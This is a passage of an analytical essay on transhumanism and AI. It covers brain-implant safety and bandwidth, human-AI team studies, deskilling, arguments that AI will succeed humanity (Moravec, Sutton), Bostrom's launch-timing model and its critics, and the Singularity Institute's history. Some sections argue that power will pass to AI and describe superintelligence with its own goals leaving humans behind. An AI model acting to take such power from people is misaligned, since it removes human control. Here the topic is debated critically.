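Few people have had these implants for long. Xing, Zhang and Tu (2026), in *Clinical safety assessment of implanted brain-computer interfaces*, cite one review that counted 67 people in long-term trials between 1998 and 2023, and another, with looser criteria, that counted 214. Of the 112 studies reviewed in *Toward the Clinical Translation of Implantable Brain–Computer Interfaces for Motor Impairment*, 63% had just one participant.

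The best safety data come from BrainGate, which followed 14 people for a total of 12,203 days. Investigators attributed 68 adverse events to the device and classed six of them as serious. That is about two events per person for each year with an implant, and a serious one every five or six years. About half of the 68 events were skin problems around the incision or the socket in the scalp, and no one had an infection inside the skull that required hospital treatment. Two people with earlier brain injuries had seizures soon after surgery, when they were not receiving anti-seizure drugs or their treatment had been interrupted.

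Neuralink's implant is wireless and needs no socket, which should prevent many of the skin problems. LatestLY's *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Reaches 21 Global Trial Participants* reported no serious adverse events by January 2026, but two years is short for a device a healthy person might want to keep for fifty. Devices also wear out. Researchers who removed ten electrode arrays after roughly three to six years found damage to the coating, insulation and tips.

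Someone who cannot speak may reasonably accept these risks, but a healthy person would be undergoing brain surgery just to control a computer better than with a mouse. A method without surgery would change this trade-off, and Meta AI's *From Brain Waves to Words* describes progress in decoding text from outside the skull. In Meta's original experiment, though, volunteers typed on a keyboard while a scanner recorded their brain activity, so the system could not have produced text faster than they typed.

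### What a faster connection would carry

In 1993, Vinge thought that even 100 bits a second would greatly help stroke patients who otherwise had to rely on menu-driven computer interfaces. Neuralink's record is about a ninth of that rate. Vinge also estimated that a connection to the optic nerve might carry a million bits a second, but only if surgeons could place an enormous web of electrodes with great precision.

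Bostrom's main objection to brain implants, in *Superintelligence* (2014), was that healthy people already have a fast connection for data through their eyes. The eyes send the brain nearly ten million bits a second, and a large part of the brain is specialised for interpreting them. A person can therefore get most of the benefit of an implant more safely and cheaply by looking at a screen, and an external computer is much easier to upgrade. Extra data would not help a person think or learn faster unless the parts of the brain that interpret it also improved. Those parts include almost the whole brain, so Bostrom concluded that the person would need an artificial replacement for all of it, which amounts to building an AI.

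He also doubted that anyone could copy knowledge directly from one mind to another. Computers can exchange files because they share standard formats, but each brain stores concepts in its own way, and engineers would have to work out the meaning of billions of connections in each person. So far, implants that send signals into the brain have produced sensations far simpler than concepts. In one study that Xing and colleagues describe, five people received more than 170 million electrical pulses over up to ten years, which made them feel touches.

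Musk was more concerned with output than input, and his figure of less than one bit a second is about right. English text carries roughly one bit per letter, because most letters are easy to predict, so someone who writes 5,000 words in a day averages about 0.3 bits a second over 24 hours. But the average is low mainly because people spend most of the day asleep or with nothing to write. A faster connection would let the same person send those words sooner, but it wouldn't give her more to say.

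Zheng and Meister (2025), two neuroscientists at the California Institute of Technology, found a similar limit in people working as fast as they could. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, they calculated the information rate of typing, speaking, playing video games and competing in memory contests. The rate was usually around 10 bits a second, although the senses take in about a billion. They predicted that Musk's brain would also communicate with a computer at about 10 bits a second through an implant, and suggested that he use a telephone instead.

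Neuralink's results fit this prediction quite well. ElonX's *How does Neuralink measure the performance of its interface?* reports that Arbaugh reached 9.51 bits a second in 2024, when about 15% of his electrodes were working. The record in October 2026 was only 19% higher. If the number of working electrodes had been the main limit, a full set should have raised the speed much more.

Paradromics, a competitor, claims that its device can carry more than 200 bits a second. It tested the device in sheep by playing sequences of tones and working out which tones the animal had heard from activity in the hearing region of its brain. This shows that an implant can carry far more than 10 bits a second, but the experiment didn't test whether an animal or a person can deliberately produce that much.

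The estimate of 10 bits a second may leave out what people can imagine faster than they can express. A person can picture a face in a moment but needs several minutes to describe it, and an implant that could read the picture would save her that time. Such an implant might be very useful to artists and designers, but they would still have to imagine the face at the ordinary speed.

So the first premise is true of people with paralysis and mostly false of everyone else. Kurzweil's plan avoids the difficulty better than Musk's because it adds thinking capacity outside the skull, not just a faster connection to a computer. But nobody has built the tiny robots it requires, and the 2030s, when he expected them, are close. If they worked, nearly all of the thinking would happen in the machine, so it would matter whether the combined mind would still want what the person wanted.

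### Who would be in charge

A merged mind might keep human goals if the human part made the important decisions, but people take time to decide. If an AI does a piece of work in ten seconds and a person spends six minutes checking it, together they take 370 seconds, 37 times as long as the AI alone. If an implant saved five seconds by letting the person read the result and approve it without moving a finger, they would still take 36.5 times as long, because the delay comes from understanding the work.

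The pair could go faster if the person checked less. In a competitive market, companies that skipped the check would do more work than those that kept it, at least where mistakes were rare or did little harm. The third and fourth premises are therefore in tension, because leaving fewer decisions to the person speeds up the pair but weakens the reason to expect her goals to prevail. Governments could remove the pressure by requiring everyone to keep a human in charge, and Altman wrote in 2017 that the merge would need worldwide coordination. But people would then keep pace because of the law, which would work equally well without implants.

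Altman's own examples make the third premise look weaker. He thought the merge had already begun because phones tell people what to do, social media feeds determine how they feel and search engines determine what they think. He admitted that he had become addicted to the internet and found it very hard to resist what the algorithms pushed him to do. If these are early cases of merging, the influence runs from the machine to the person.

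Hudson (2017) replied that Altman assumed "the machines will want to bring us with them". That assumption doesn't matter for a simple tool, but a superintelligent AI might have its own goals and would have little to gain from a partner who thought far more slowly. An AI that stayed in the partnership out of concern for the person would already have goals that were good for people. The merger would then depend on solving the alignment problem, which Musk and Altman hoped merging would make less urgent. If the AI had bad goals, a direct connection to someone's brain could make things considerably worse.

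Keeping human goals is also less reassuring when only a few people merge with machines. Vinge (2005) repeated his friend Mike Gannis's joke that if people were going to turn themselves into gods, he would trust only himself to go first. Vinge took the worry seriously and proposed encouraging public research on amplifying intelligence, since nobody could ban secret military work, and letting as many people as possible benefit from the research.

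Vinge's hopes for amplification in 2005 were more modest than Kurzweil's. He thought it might let researchers keep up with events as the singularity approached and give it "some thoughtful consideration and control", even if they could not slow it down. Hyperdimensional's *Humanity's Next Leap* likewise presents the fusion of people and machines as one way for humans to keep their collective grasp on the world. To keep up in this sense, people need to understand enough of what an AI is doing, but they don't need to think as fast as it does. They can try to gain that understanding by using an ordinary computer.

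### Chess with a computer beside you

Vinge suggested allowing human-computer teams in chess tournaments, which would test this looser partnership. Programs could already beat almost all humans in 1993, but he thought few people had studied how a player might use that power "to get something even better".

In 1998, the year after he lost to Deep Blue, Garry Kasparov played a chess match against the Bulgarian grandmaster Veselin Topalov in León, Spain, with each player using a computer. According to *The Rise and Fall*, a history of these events, the match ended 3–3. A month earlier, Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 without computers. Ten games are not much evidence, but Kasparov thought the machines had cancelled out his advantage in calculating tactics.

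From 2005, online "freestyle" chess tournaments allowed any combination of people and computers. *The Chess Master and the Computer* (Kasparov, 2010) describes the first. Several grandmasters entered with powerful machines, but the winners were two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, who used three ordinary computers at once. They were good at deciding which positions the programs should examine more deeply and when to doubt the answer. Kasparov concluded that a weak player with a computer and a good method could beat a strong computer playing alone, and even a strong player with a computer and a worse method.

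That advantage did not last. Chess programs kept improving, and by the late 2010s a person who overruled the best of them was usually wrong. Players in official correspondence chess are still allowed to consult programs and take days over each move, but nearly all of their top-level games are now draws. The humans might still be adding something, but it is hard to tell, because perfect play probably leads to a draw and the programs almost never lose.

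In chess, human-computer teams stayed ahead of computers alone for perhaps ten or fifteen years after a machine beat the world champion. The teams had an advantage while each partner could catch things the other missed. They lost it once the person could catch almost nothing the program missed, even though the connection between them had not slowed.

### Experiments with human-AI pairs

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, found the same pattern in many other tasks. They combined 106 experiments, published between 2020 and 2023, that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. They expressed the differences in performance in units of standard deviation, corrected for small samples.

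| Comparison | Average difference |
|---|---|
| People with AI, against people alone | +0.64 |
| People with AI, against whichever was better alone | −0.23 |

A difference of 0.64 is a substantial benefit, meaning that the average person with AI did better than about 74% of the people without it. But a person and an AI together usually did slightly worse than the better of the two alone. The pair tended to do better than its stronger member when that was the person, and worse when it was the AI. People were apparently poor at knowing when to defer to the AI. The results were more promising for creating things, such as text or images, than for making decisions, though far fewer of the experiments tested creative tasks.

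The AI systems in these experiments were much weaker than today's, and some later studies of doctors have used stronger ones. Goh and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, randomly assigned 50 American physicians to diagnose written cases with or without GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023. The median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, while the model alone scored 92%. The doctors may have gained so little because they used the model to look things up or dismissed answers that differed from their own.

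In 2025 the same group published a second trial, in which 92 physicians decided how to treat patients described in written cases. This time the doctors with GPT-4 scored 6.5 percentage points higher than those without it, but about the same as the model alone, so the scoring still detected no benefit from adding a doctor to the model. Doctors probably contribute more in a clinic, where they can examine a patient and notice that she is frightened.

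In product development, an AI can provide some of the benefit of a human partner. In *The Cybernetic Teammate*, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2025) gave 776 professionals at the consumer-goods company Procter & Gamble a real development problem to solve alone or in pairs, with or without AI. Compared with individuals without AI, pairs without AI produced solutions that were 0.24 standard deviations better, and individuals with AI produced solutions that were 0.37 standard deviations better. No group had the AI work alone, so the study can't show how much the people contributed.

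People may also misjudge how much the partnership helps. In a 2025 experiment by METR, 16 experienced programmers completed 246 tasks on software they knew well. They took 19% longer when allowed to use AI, but afterwards believed it had made them about 20% faster. The models of early 2025 were far less capable than those of late 2026, so the slowdown is probably out of date. Their misjudgment is more worrying, because a person trying to stay in charge of an AI has to know which of them is doing the good work.

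### Whether an assistant enhances its user

One could argue that someone with a brilliant AI assistant has in effect become more intelligent. An argument by the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers in *The Extended Mind* (1998) supports this view. They imagined Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who writes everything he needs to remember in a notebook. He always carries it, looks things up easily and trusts what he finds. They argued that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for other people, so it is part of his mind.

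An AI assistant on a phone is nearly always available and easy to consult. But Otto can trust his notebook because he wrote down only things he had already accepted, whereas an assistant often gives its user conclusions she has never considered. If she accepts them without thinking, the new ability belongs to the machine. If she checks them, she is treating the assistant like a colleague, and having a clever colleague does not make a person cleverer. Using an assistant therefore doesn't usually count as enhancement, even though it can greatly increase what she gets done.

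A simple way to test what people can still do on their own is to take the AI assistant away. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) studied four Polish clinics that had introduced an AI to highlight growths in the bowel, some of which can become cancerous. Doctors there still did some examinations without the AI. They found at least one such growth in 28.4% of these unassisted examinations before the AI was introduced and in 22.4% afterwards. Nobody assigned the examinations at random, so the patients or the workload might also have changed, but the doctors were experienced and the fall is large enough to matter.

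Randomised experiments have had similar results with people who are still learning. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, asked 52 programmers to learn unfamiliar programming tools. Those who could use an AI assistant averaged 50% on a quiz on the tools afterwards, compared with 67% for those who worked without one.

The loss seems to depend on how people use the AI. *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani and colleagues, 2025) studied nearly a thousand high-school students practising mathematics in Turkey. Access to an ordinary chatbot raised their practice marks by 48%, but in an exam without it they did 17% worse than students who had practised without AI. A second version, which gave hints prepared by teachers rather than simply providing answers, raised practice marks by 127% and largely avoided the harm, but the students who used it did no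 better in the exam than those who had practised without AI.

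## Whether people take part or are succeeded

In chess, people stopped adding much to the computer's play once it made almost no mistakes they could catch. If the same happens in science, business and government, machines will do most of what matters, and people who have not been greatly enhanced will mainly watch. Transhumanists and their allies disagree about how bad that would be. Some regard superintelligent machines as humanity's heirs, while others think the people alive now must be able to share in the change.

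### Machines as heirs

Moravec's *Mind Children* (1988) makes the best-known case for machines as humanity's heirs. He expected robots to become as complex as people within a century and then to surpass them. He called these robots the children of our minds because they would inherit human knowledge and culture instead of human genes. People would benefit from the robots' work for a time but eventually, like aged parents, would "silently fade away". Moravec thought little need be lost, since the machines could remember almost everything about us.

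Moravec also described how a person might join the machines. A robot surgeon would replace the brain with a computer simulation, layer by layer, while the patient stayed awake and checked that nothing felt different. People could therefore take part in the future he imagined, but he did not think it would be a failure if they stayed out of it.

Richard Sutton, a computer scientist who shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, defended a similar view in a 2023 talk on "AI succession". In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he gave his reasons in four steps:

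1. Nobody speaks for humanity as a whole, so people will not settle on a common policy.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They will not stop at the human level.
4. Over time, the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power.

He concluded that power will pass to AI or to people augmented with it. He said we can either be horrified by these successors or think of them as our offspring and be proud.

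Sutton's first step is doubtful, because governments without a common ruler did agree to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. The fourth is not obviously true among humans, since the cleverest people seldom govern the rest, though a much larger gap in intelligence may matter more. But even if he is right about all four, he has shown only that succession will happen, not that we should be proud of it. Transhumanists don't conclude that we should be proud of death just because it has been inevitable for everyone so far.

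Whether people should be proud of their successors depends on what those successors are like. Hardly anyone would want Bostrom's paperclip machine as an heir. Parents can expect a child to share many of their feelings, because the child has a human brain and grows up among people, but nobody can yet expect that of a machine. Someone who wants worthy heirs therefore has to solve much of the alignment problem first. They also have to find out whether the machines are conscious, because machines that aren't conscious couldn't enjoy the world they inherited.

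### People as their own successors

Vinge asked in 1993 what people should wish for if they could shape the singularity as they liked. He answered that humans should "become their own successors", and that their knowledge of their roots should temper whatever injustice occurred. People who preferred to stay as they were would get kind treatment, perhaps even the appearance of being masters of godlike slaves. He presumably wrote only of an appearance because he doubted that they could really be in charge.

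Some other outcomes frightened him more than extinction. Superhuman systems might still need components with roughly human intelligence, and might use some of these minds only to process signals. Others might be very like us, but so single-minded that a person like that would be put in a mental hospital today. These minds might be the closest things left to human beings.

Bostrom made participation a requirement. His reasons for wide access included fairness, solidarity and the relief of suffering. He also appealed to self-interest, because the more people have the chance to become posthuman, the more likely you and those you care about are to be among them. Another reason was that more people might explore more of the posthuman realm, but this does not specifically favour existing people, since newly created posthumans could explore it just as well.

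Bostrom used a thought experiment to explain why existing people matter. He compared letting the present population continue to live with killing all six billion people instantly and painlessly and replacing them with six billion very similar people. He thought we should strongly resist the exchange, because six billion people would have died against their will. He concluded by analogy that as many existing humans as possible should get the opportunity to become posthuman. Adding a new set of posthumans to the population would not be enough, and replacing the population with them would be worse.

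This is a good argument against anyone who would kill people to make room for better beings. But it relies mostly on the wrongness of killing, and humanity might fade away without anyone being killed, like the aged parents in Moravec's comparison. People could live out ordinary lives and have fewer children in each generation while machines took over more of the world. Human generations already replace one another without anyone doing wrong. If gradual succession is wrong, it must be for another reason, such as that people who wanted to live longer, or to have descendants who mattered, never got the chance.

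The analogy is weaker still for posthumans who live alongside everyone else. Creating them kills nobody. It may be unfair if only a few existing people can join them, but that is a much smaller wrong than six billion deaths. The replacements in the example are also no better off than the originals. A strict utilitarian, who wants as much well-being as possible regardless of whose it is, might accept the exchange if the new people were far happier. Most people would probably still refuse, which suggests that they care about particular people as well as total well-being.

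### Whether the successor would be you

Taking part is a different kind of benefit if the person who begins the process does not survive it. Bostrom compared this difficulty to one in Christian theology, where some souls are purified before they enter heaven and lose many of their former bodily attributes. A sceptic may doubt that the mind that arrives is the person who died. In the case of enhancement, Bostrom replied that people survive some very large changes. An education can transform someone's intellectual life, and a cure for a lethal disease can add decades to their life, but nobody thinks that either ends the original person's existence.

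These examples cover the early steps better than the later ones. Vinge thought that no mind of fixed capacity could live forever, because within a few millennia it would only be repeating itself. It would have to grow to go on living, and he wondered what kinship it could feel with its original self once it had grown great enough. He also expected superhuman minds to copy and merge parts of themselves, so there might be no definite answer to whether one of them was the same person as a particular human who had lived earlier.

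If she does not survive, becoming posthuman is a way of having an heir, much as in Moravec's picture, except that she has chosen it and the heir remembers being her. Bostrom was prepared to accept something like this. He wrote that preserving personal identity "is not everything", and that someone might be satisfied if parts of herself flourished in a being that was no longer her. He recommended exploring in small steps, since people may not know which parts they would give up until they understand the options better. For someone who agrees with him, the main difference between the two camps is whether people choose their successors or have successors imposed on them.

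Whether an upload is the same person as the one scanned also affects how many lives the technology could save. If it is not, a dying man who is uploaded has still died, and the upload is only a very good copy of him. Rejuvenating his body is a safer basis for counting lives saved, because his own brain keeps working.

### Machines that stay in service

Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, wants superintelligent machines to be tools that benefit people rather than succeed them. In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, a November 2025 essay, he described very advanced AI that always works in the service of people. It would have limits on its autonomy and would tend to concentrate on particular problems, such as diagnosing diseases or finding cleaner energy. He had argued a few months earlier that developers should build AI for people, not to be a person.

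By Bostrom's definition, a system that surpasses doctors at diagnosis but can do little else is not a superintelligence, and neither was Deep Blue. The proposal is attractive partly because a machine with narrow abilities and no plans of its own should be easier to control. Such machines might still cure diseases and even slow aging. The proposal is harder to apply to a machine that surpasses people in every field. Vinge wrote that such a machine would not be humanity's tool, any more than humans are the tools of rabbits.

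Vinge also thought that rules strict enough to make a superhuman machine safe would leave it clearly less able than machines without them, so competing developers would favour the more dangerous kind. Suleyman's approach therefore needs either similar limits on all developers or narrow systems good enough to satisfy most customers.

Vinge still found it wonderful to imagine a willing slave with a thousand times a person's abilities, which could grant every safe wish and have 99.9% of its time left over. But he added that one of his own wishes might be to become such a being. Keeping ordinary humans in charge may therefore require limiting both the machines and what people can ask of them.

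### The daily death toll

Bostrom also saw wide access as a reason to hurry. In 2003 he wrote that 150,000 people died every day without access to the technologies that might have made them posthuman, and that the sooner those technologies came, the fewer people would miss out on them. His argument assumed that other things were equal, which they are not if haste makes it more likely that everybody dies. In the same paragraph, he called global security the transhumanist project's most fundamental requirement.

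A simple calculation shows how much safety a delay has to buy. At 150,000 a day, about 55 million people die each year, which is roughly 0.7% of some 8 billion. On that count alone, a year's delay pays only if it cuts the risk of extinction by more than about 0.7 percentage points. This assumes that:

1. a successful superintelligence would prevent practically all of these deaths, and would do so a year later if people built it a year later;
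2. an unsuccessful one would kill everybody;
3. every life counts the same, however old the person is;
4. only people who are alive now count.

The threshold is slightly too high, because some of those who die during the wait would otherwise have died in the catastrophe. If the risk is 50% now, a reduction of about 0.35 percentage points is enough. The threshold also halves if the machine could prevent only half of the deaths. Slow clinical trials make less difference than one might expect, because even if a treatment for aging takes twenty years to test, starting a year later means finishing a year later, unless human researchers make progress in the meantime.

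Far more people would die during a long pause. Over forty years, at a constant death rate of 0.7% a year, about a quarter of the people now alive would die, and the real share would be higher because they would be getting older. Someone who puts the risk at 95% now and 20% after the pause should still wait, since about 60% of people would then survive on average, instead of 5%. Someone who puts it at 10% now should not wait, because a quarter of people would die before the machine was built, even if it were then perfectly safe. Two people who both count only the living can therefore disagree about a pause because they estimate the risk differently.

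### People who do not exist yet

The fourth assumption matters most. In *Astronomical Waste*, also from 2003, Bostrom took into account everyone who might ever live. He estimated that the galaxies in our region of the universe could support so many people that each second of delay in settling them loses at least 10¹⁴ potential lives. Even so, he concluded that avoiding extinction matters more than speed, because galaxies last for billions of years and a short delay loses only a tiny fraction of the possible future, while extinction loses all of it.

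If the future could last a billion years and each year is worth the same, a year's delay loses a billionth of the future's value. The delay is therefore worthwhile if it cuts the risk of extinction by more than a ten-millionth of a percentage point. That threshold is about seven million times lower than the threshold for existing people. Bostrom made the same comparison in reverse, writing that reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over ten million years.

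The result depends on whether failing to create a happy person is a loss at all like a death. Many people think it is not, because nobody exists to miss out. But someone can reject Bostrom's enormous totals and still think it would be very bad if the present generation were the last. Even a modest concern for the next few centuries would make safety much more valuable.

Counting future lives also makes it less important who lives them. If what matters is the amount of well-being over a billion years, happy machines could supply it just as well as human descendants could, and Moravec's succession need not be a catastrophe. The replacement experiment suggests, by contrast, that existing people are not interchangeable with new ones. But caring only about existing people makes preventing 55 million deaths a year so urgent. Someone who wants both caution and a human share in the future needs to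 value future people and present ones separately, because neither calculation alone supports both.

### Bostrom's calculation of 2026

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) considered existing people and left future generations for later work. He compared humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a risky operation, and rejected the comparison between building superintelligence and playing Russian roulette. About 170,000 people now die every day, and in his comparison everyone alive will eventually die without the operation.

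In his simplest model, people have 40 more years to live on average. If superintelligence gave everyone the death rate of a healthy twenty-year-old, they would have about 1,400. Launching it with a probability *x* of killing everybody at once therefore raises life expectancy if

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

This is true whenever *x* is below about 97%. The table gives the highest risk at which launching still raises quality-adjusted life expectancy.

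| Years of life left after a successful launch | Quality of life unchanged | Twice as good | Ten times as good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,400 | 97.1% | 98.6% | 99.7% |
| 60 | 33.3% | 66.7% | 93.3% |

Bostrom has said that the model is meant to show when life expectancy would rise, not what risk is acceptable. He pointed out in the paper that few people would toss a coin to decide whether to die at once or live twice as long. The threshold also depends heavily on how much people care about the distant future. If each year counts for 3% less than the year before, a rate he used in later models, the threshold falls from 97% to about 44%, assuming quality of life stays the same. He presented this discount as a preference for getting good things sooner. Someone who doubts that she will be the same person in a thousand years has another reason to discount later years.

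He then asked how long to wait if safety research steadily reduces the risk. Under the basic model's assumptions, it is best to launch when the risk falls to

(*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *r*)

where *m*₀ is the yearly death rate without superintelligence, *m*₁ is the rate with it, and *r* is the rate at which the risk declines. Bostrom set *m*₀ at 2.5%, because a constant rate of 2.5% gives an average of 40 more years. If the risk falls by 10% a year, people should then launch once it is down to about 19%.

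However, real death rates are low for most of life and rise steeply in old age. A rate of 2.5% would mean about 200 million deaths next year, but 170,000 people die each day, which is 62 million a year, or 0.78% of 8 billion people. At that rate, the same formula implies waiting until the risk is about 6%. The table compares the delays, assuming the risk falls by 10% a year.

| Risk of launching now | Bostrom's delay | Delay at the present death rate |
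|---|---|---|
| 5% | none | none |
| 20% | 8 months | 11 years |
| 50% | 9 years | 20 years |
| 80% | 14 years | 24 years |

The longer delays in the last column are somewhat too long, since today's population will die at a higher rate as it ages. But short waits come out best in the model in large part because its death rate is about three times too high for the next few years.

Bostrom's more detailed models separate the time before anyone can build general AI from a pause between building it and deploying it fully. He expected safety research to go fastest just after such a system exists, because researchers could then study the system itself and use its help. In many of his scenarios, the best pause at that stage lasts a few months or years. He summarized this as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He also warned that a pause could drive the work into secret military projects, or let faster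 chips accumulate and cause a sudden jump when it ended. Because of these complications, he wrote that the analysis did not by itself support any particular policy.

### The replies

In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit objected that the models leave out things people want, such as happy lives for their children and a world that does not end. Another participant applied the reasoning to earlier generations, who also faced certain death. By that reasoning, they should have gambled everything on small chances of immortality, and if they had, humanity would probably have died out long ago. This is a serious objection to using the models as a complete guide, since everyone now alive benefits because earlier people did not reason this way.

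Bostrom replied that he would not endorse the existing-people view as the whole truth, but said it could be one view among several in a more complex morality. He also thought it came closer to what governments do than giving equal weight to everyone who might ever live. A defender of the paper cited a survey by Stefan Schubert and colleagues in which people did not find human extinction uniquely bad when asked in the plainest way. Far more did when the researchers described a very good future that extinction would prevent. Their answers seem to depend a good deal on what they have in mind.

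Kulveit also expected others to quote the conclusion without its assumptions. Clark (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic, introduced the paper in *Import AI 445* under the headline "Superintelligence could save and extend lives, so we should go for it". He added that slowing down might make sense at the very end, but the headline omits the fact that the models leave out future generations.

In *Full speed ahead!*, Haggstrom criticised Bostrom for not discussing consent. He thought requiring everyone's agreement would amount to a ban, but that developers should have the support of a solid majority of the world's population before building a superintelligence. He also doubted that an ordinary person would accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 for the prospect of living to a thousand. In the models, older people should generally want an earlier launch than younger people,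 but Haggstrom, who was 58, wanted caution, partly because he cared about future generations.

The demand for consent fits the replacement experiment, in which the wrong was that people died against their will. The 170,000 people who die each day have not agreed to wait either, so consent alone does not show that delay is right. But exposing billions of healthy people to a new danger is different from failing to rescue people from a disease. Doctors do not operate on an unwilling patient even when the operation would probably lengthen the patient's life.

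Human enhancement could make the choice much easier. Bostrom considered what would happen if people became confident that, within five years and without superintelligence, medicine would cut the rate of age-related decline by 90%. They could then wait fifty years for safer AI with no greater risk of death than they would face by waiting less than ten years now. Anti-aging research is therefore valuable even to someone who expects a superintelligence to do it far better, because fewer people would die while waiting for safer AI.

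## How one movement became separate organisations

The *Singularitarians*, a group that formed within transhumanism around 2000, saw much less reason than Bostrom to work on anti-aging medicine while waiting for a superintelligence. They thought building one was the quickest way to get everything else transhumanists wanted, so they did not work on the other projects.

According to the *Singularitarian FAQ*, which Gordon Worley edited, a Singularitarian had to believe the singularity was coming and work to bring it about. Worley called the group an outgrowth of the transhumanist community that worked only on the technologies needed to produce the singularity. In his view, other advances would become moot or could wait for the rapid progress afterwards. He hoped to reach someone who would "go on to help code the Seed AI" instead of dying as a starving artist.

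How far this lowers the value of other work depends on how soon people expect superintelligence. If a treatment for aging would take thirty years to develop, someone who sees a 90% chance that a friendly superintelligence will arrive sooner should value the project at about a tenth of what it would otherwise be worth. At a 20% chance, it keeps four-fifths of its value. But Worley reported that Singularitarians' estimates all fell before about 2030, and that most thought a disaster would probably be the reason if nothing had happened by then. On that view, slow work on enhancement is very unlikely to be useful. They neglected the possibility that AI would take longer, which is when a thirty-year project matters most. Their dates may yet prove roughly right, but a project started in 2000 would now be mostly finished.

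### The Singularity Institute

Yudkowsky designed the Singularity Institute around the same ranking. In *The Plan to Singularity*, he planned for it to fund a first prototype, provide legal and web services for volunteer programmers, and pay for the final seed AI. It would start with one or two full-time developers and grow to a couple of dozen people if it found a major sponsor. He hoped for foundation grants at first and gifts from Silicon Valley millionaires later. He didn't count on small donors, because even institutions that ask for small gifts typically get 80% of their money from a few large ones.

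He thought the easiest path required the support of few people. He wanted "rich Singularitarians in Silicon Valley", programmers who believed in seed AI, supercomputer companies that would either believe in the project or look away when it was time to run the final program, and politicians who would not interfere. He doubted that all this was possible, since other people would eventually hear about the singularity. He also wrote that most Singularitarians wanted to share the singularity with as much of humanity as possible, but the public had little part in the plan except as beneficiaries.

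He did find a rich backer in Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal. Hughes (2012), in *The Politics of Transhumanism and the Techno-Millennial Imagination, 1626–2030*, names Thiel as the principal funder of both the institute and the Methuselah Foundation, which works on aging. The two projects therefore still had a donor in common after they had split into separate organisations. Thiel had pledged $3.5 million to the foundation in 2006. James Hughes, a sociologist who ran the World Transhumanist Association in the mid-2000s, strongly disliked Thiel's politics.

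By April 2001 Yudkowsky had marked much of his plan as obsolete. He now wanted a private team to build the seed AI, and thought the wider AI industry he had hoped to create might be unnecessary. As he came to fear what such a machine might do, the institute's staff turned from building one to studying how to make one safe. From 2006 they also ran a conference, the Singularity Summit, where people interested in AI met people interested in longer lives. In December 2012 they sold the conference to Singularity University, a training organisation that Kurzweil and the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis had launched in 2009. A month later the institute became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI.

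According to the announcement, the institute had agreed as part of the sale to change its name, so that people would stop confusing the two organisations. The new name looks like a deliberate break with transhumanism, but MIRI's decision in January 2024 to work for an international halt is much better evidence that its aims had changed.

### Rights, access and longer lives

The World Transhumanist Association (WTA) had different priorities. Devine (2006) noted in *Natasha Interviews Dr. James Hughes, PhD* that the WTA's website described three core programmes, the first of which was on the rights of the person. Another was a campaign for longer lives, which SourceWatch, a wiki about lobbying, describes as a call for a multinational research programme to slow aging. A third encouraged balanced portrayals of enhancement in popular culture, and none of the three involved building an AI.

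In March 2005, the association's board voted unanimously to support more capable AI for the benefit of humanity, according to First Things' *Should Machines One Day Be Given the Right to Vote* (2005). The board held that any system powerful enough to be a risk needed adequate safeguards, and that sentient machines would deserve moral consideration. It treated AI as one more technology that people should develop safely and share fairly.

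Hughes wanted allies who already had political demands. *Democratic Transhumanism* (Hughes, 2006) lists disabled people seeking assistive technology or cures, feminists defending reproductive rights, campaigners against drug laws, and gay and transgender people who wanted more ways to have children. A new medicine or a change in the law could help any of them within a few years. A seed AI would not help them until it worked, so the Singularitarians had less reason to build such a coalition and less to offer it.

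### What the members expected

Hughes also surveyed the association's members, and more than 1,100 responded to two early surveys. *The Compatibility of Religious and Transhumanist Views of Metaphysics, Suffering, Virtue* (Hughes, 2007) dates these to 2004 and 2005, though elsewhere Hughes dates the first to 2003. He used the results to find ten statements that could identify a transhumanist. About 95% of respondents agreed that people have a right to use technology to extend their capacities, 92% that it would be good if people could become many times more intelligent, and 80% that it would be good to live for hundreds of years.

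AI appears in the ten statements only indirectly. One is about the well-being of all sentient beings, including artificial intellects, and 81% agreed with it. In response to another, 78% said they would consider uploading their minds if they had no other way to continue as a conscious person. None is about whether anyone should build a superintelligent machine. Hughes could therefore describe a typical transhumanist without mentioning such machines, though this doesn't show that members were uninterested in them, since he chose the statements they agreed on most.

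Four surveys give some idea of how many people expected a sudden transformation.

| Group and year | Respondents | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Extropians' list, 2002 | number not given | 2017 was the average year expected for the next radical breakthrough; 21% expected no single event |
| Bruce Klein's contacts, 2007 | 888 | about half expected AI to surpass human intelligence before 2050 |
| WTA members, 2007 | number not given | almost a third expected "abrupt, cataclysmic, worldwide social change" by 2040 |
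| Audience of a transhumanist think tank, 2013 | more than 400 | almost half supported both transhumanism and singularitarianism; a quarter supported only transhumanism |

The extropian figures come from Hughes (2002), in *The Politics of Transhumanism 2.0*. The question allowed for a breakthrough in medicine or nanotechnology as well as AI. Klein had founded the Immortality Institute, a forum on life extension, but by 2007 he worked for Goertzel's company Novamente and the Singularity Institute, as Müller and Bostrom mention in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*. AI Impacts' *Klein AGI Survey* describes his respondents only as "friends", so they were not a random sample.

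The 2007 result is the most useful one for the association, which then had about 5,000 members. Reynolds (2008), in *Transhumanists as Nihilists*, was surprised that so many members promoted technologies they expected to cause a cataclysm. He took "cataclysm" to mean something bad, though some respondents may have taken it to mean only something very large. The question also covered all emerging technologies. Even so, about two-thirds of the members did not say they expected a cataclysm by 2040. Hughes likewise wrote in 2012 that only a minority of transhumanists expected a singularity by 2050.

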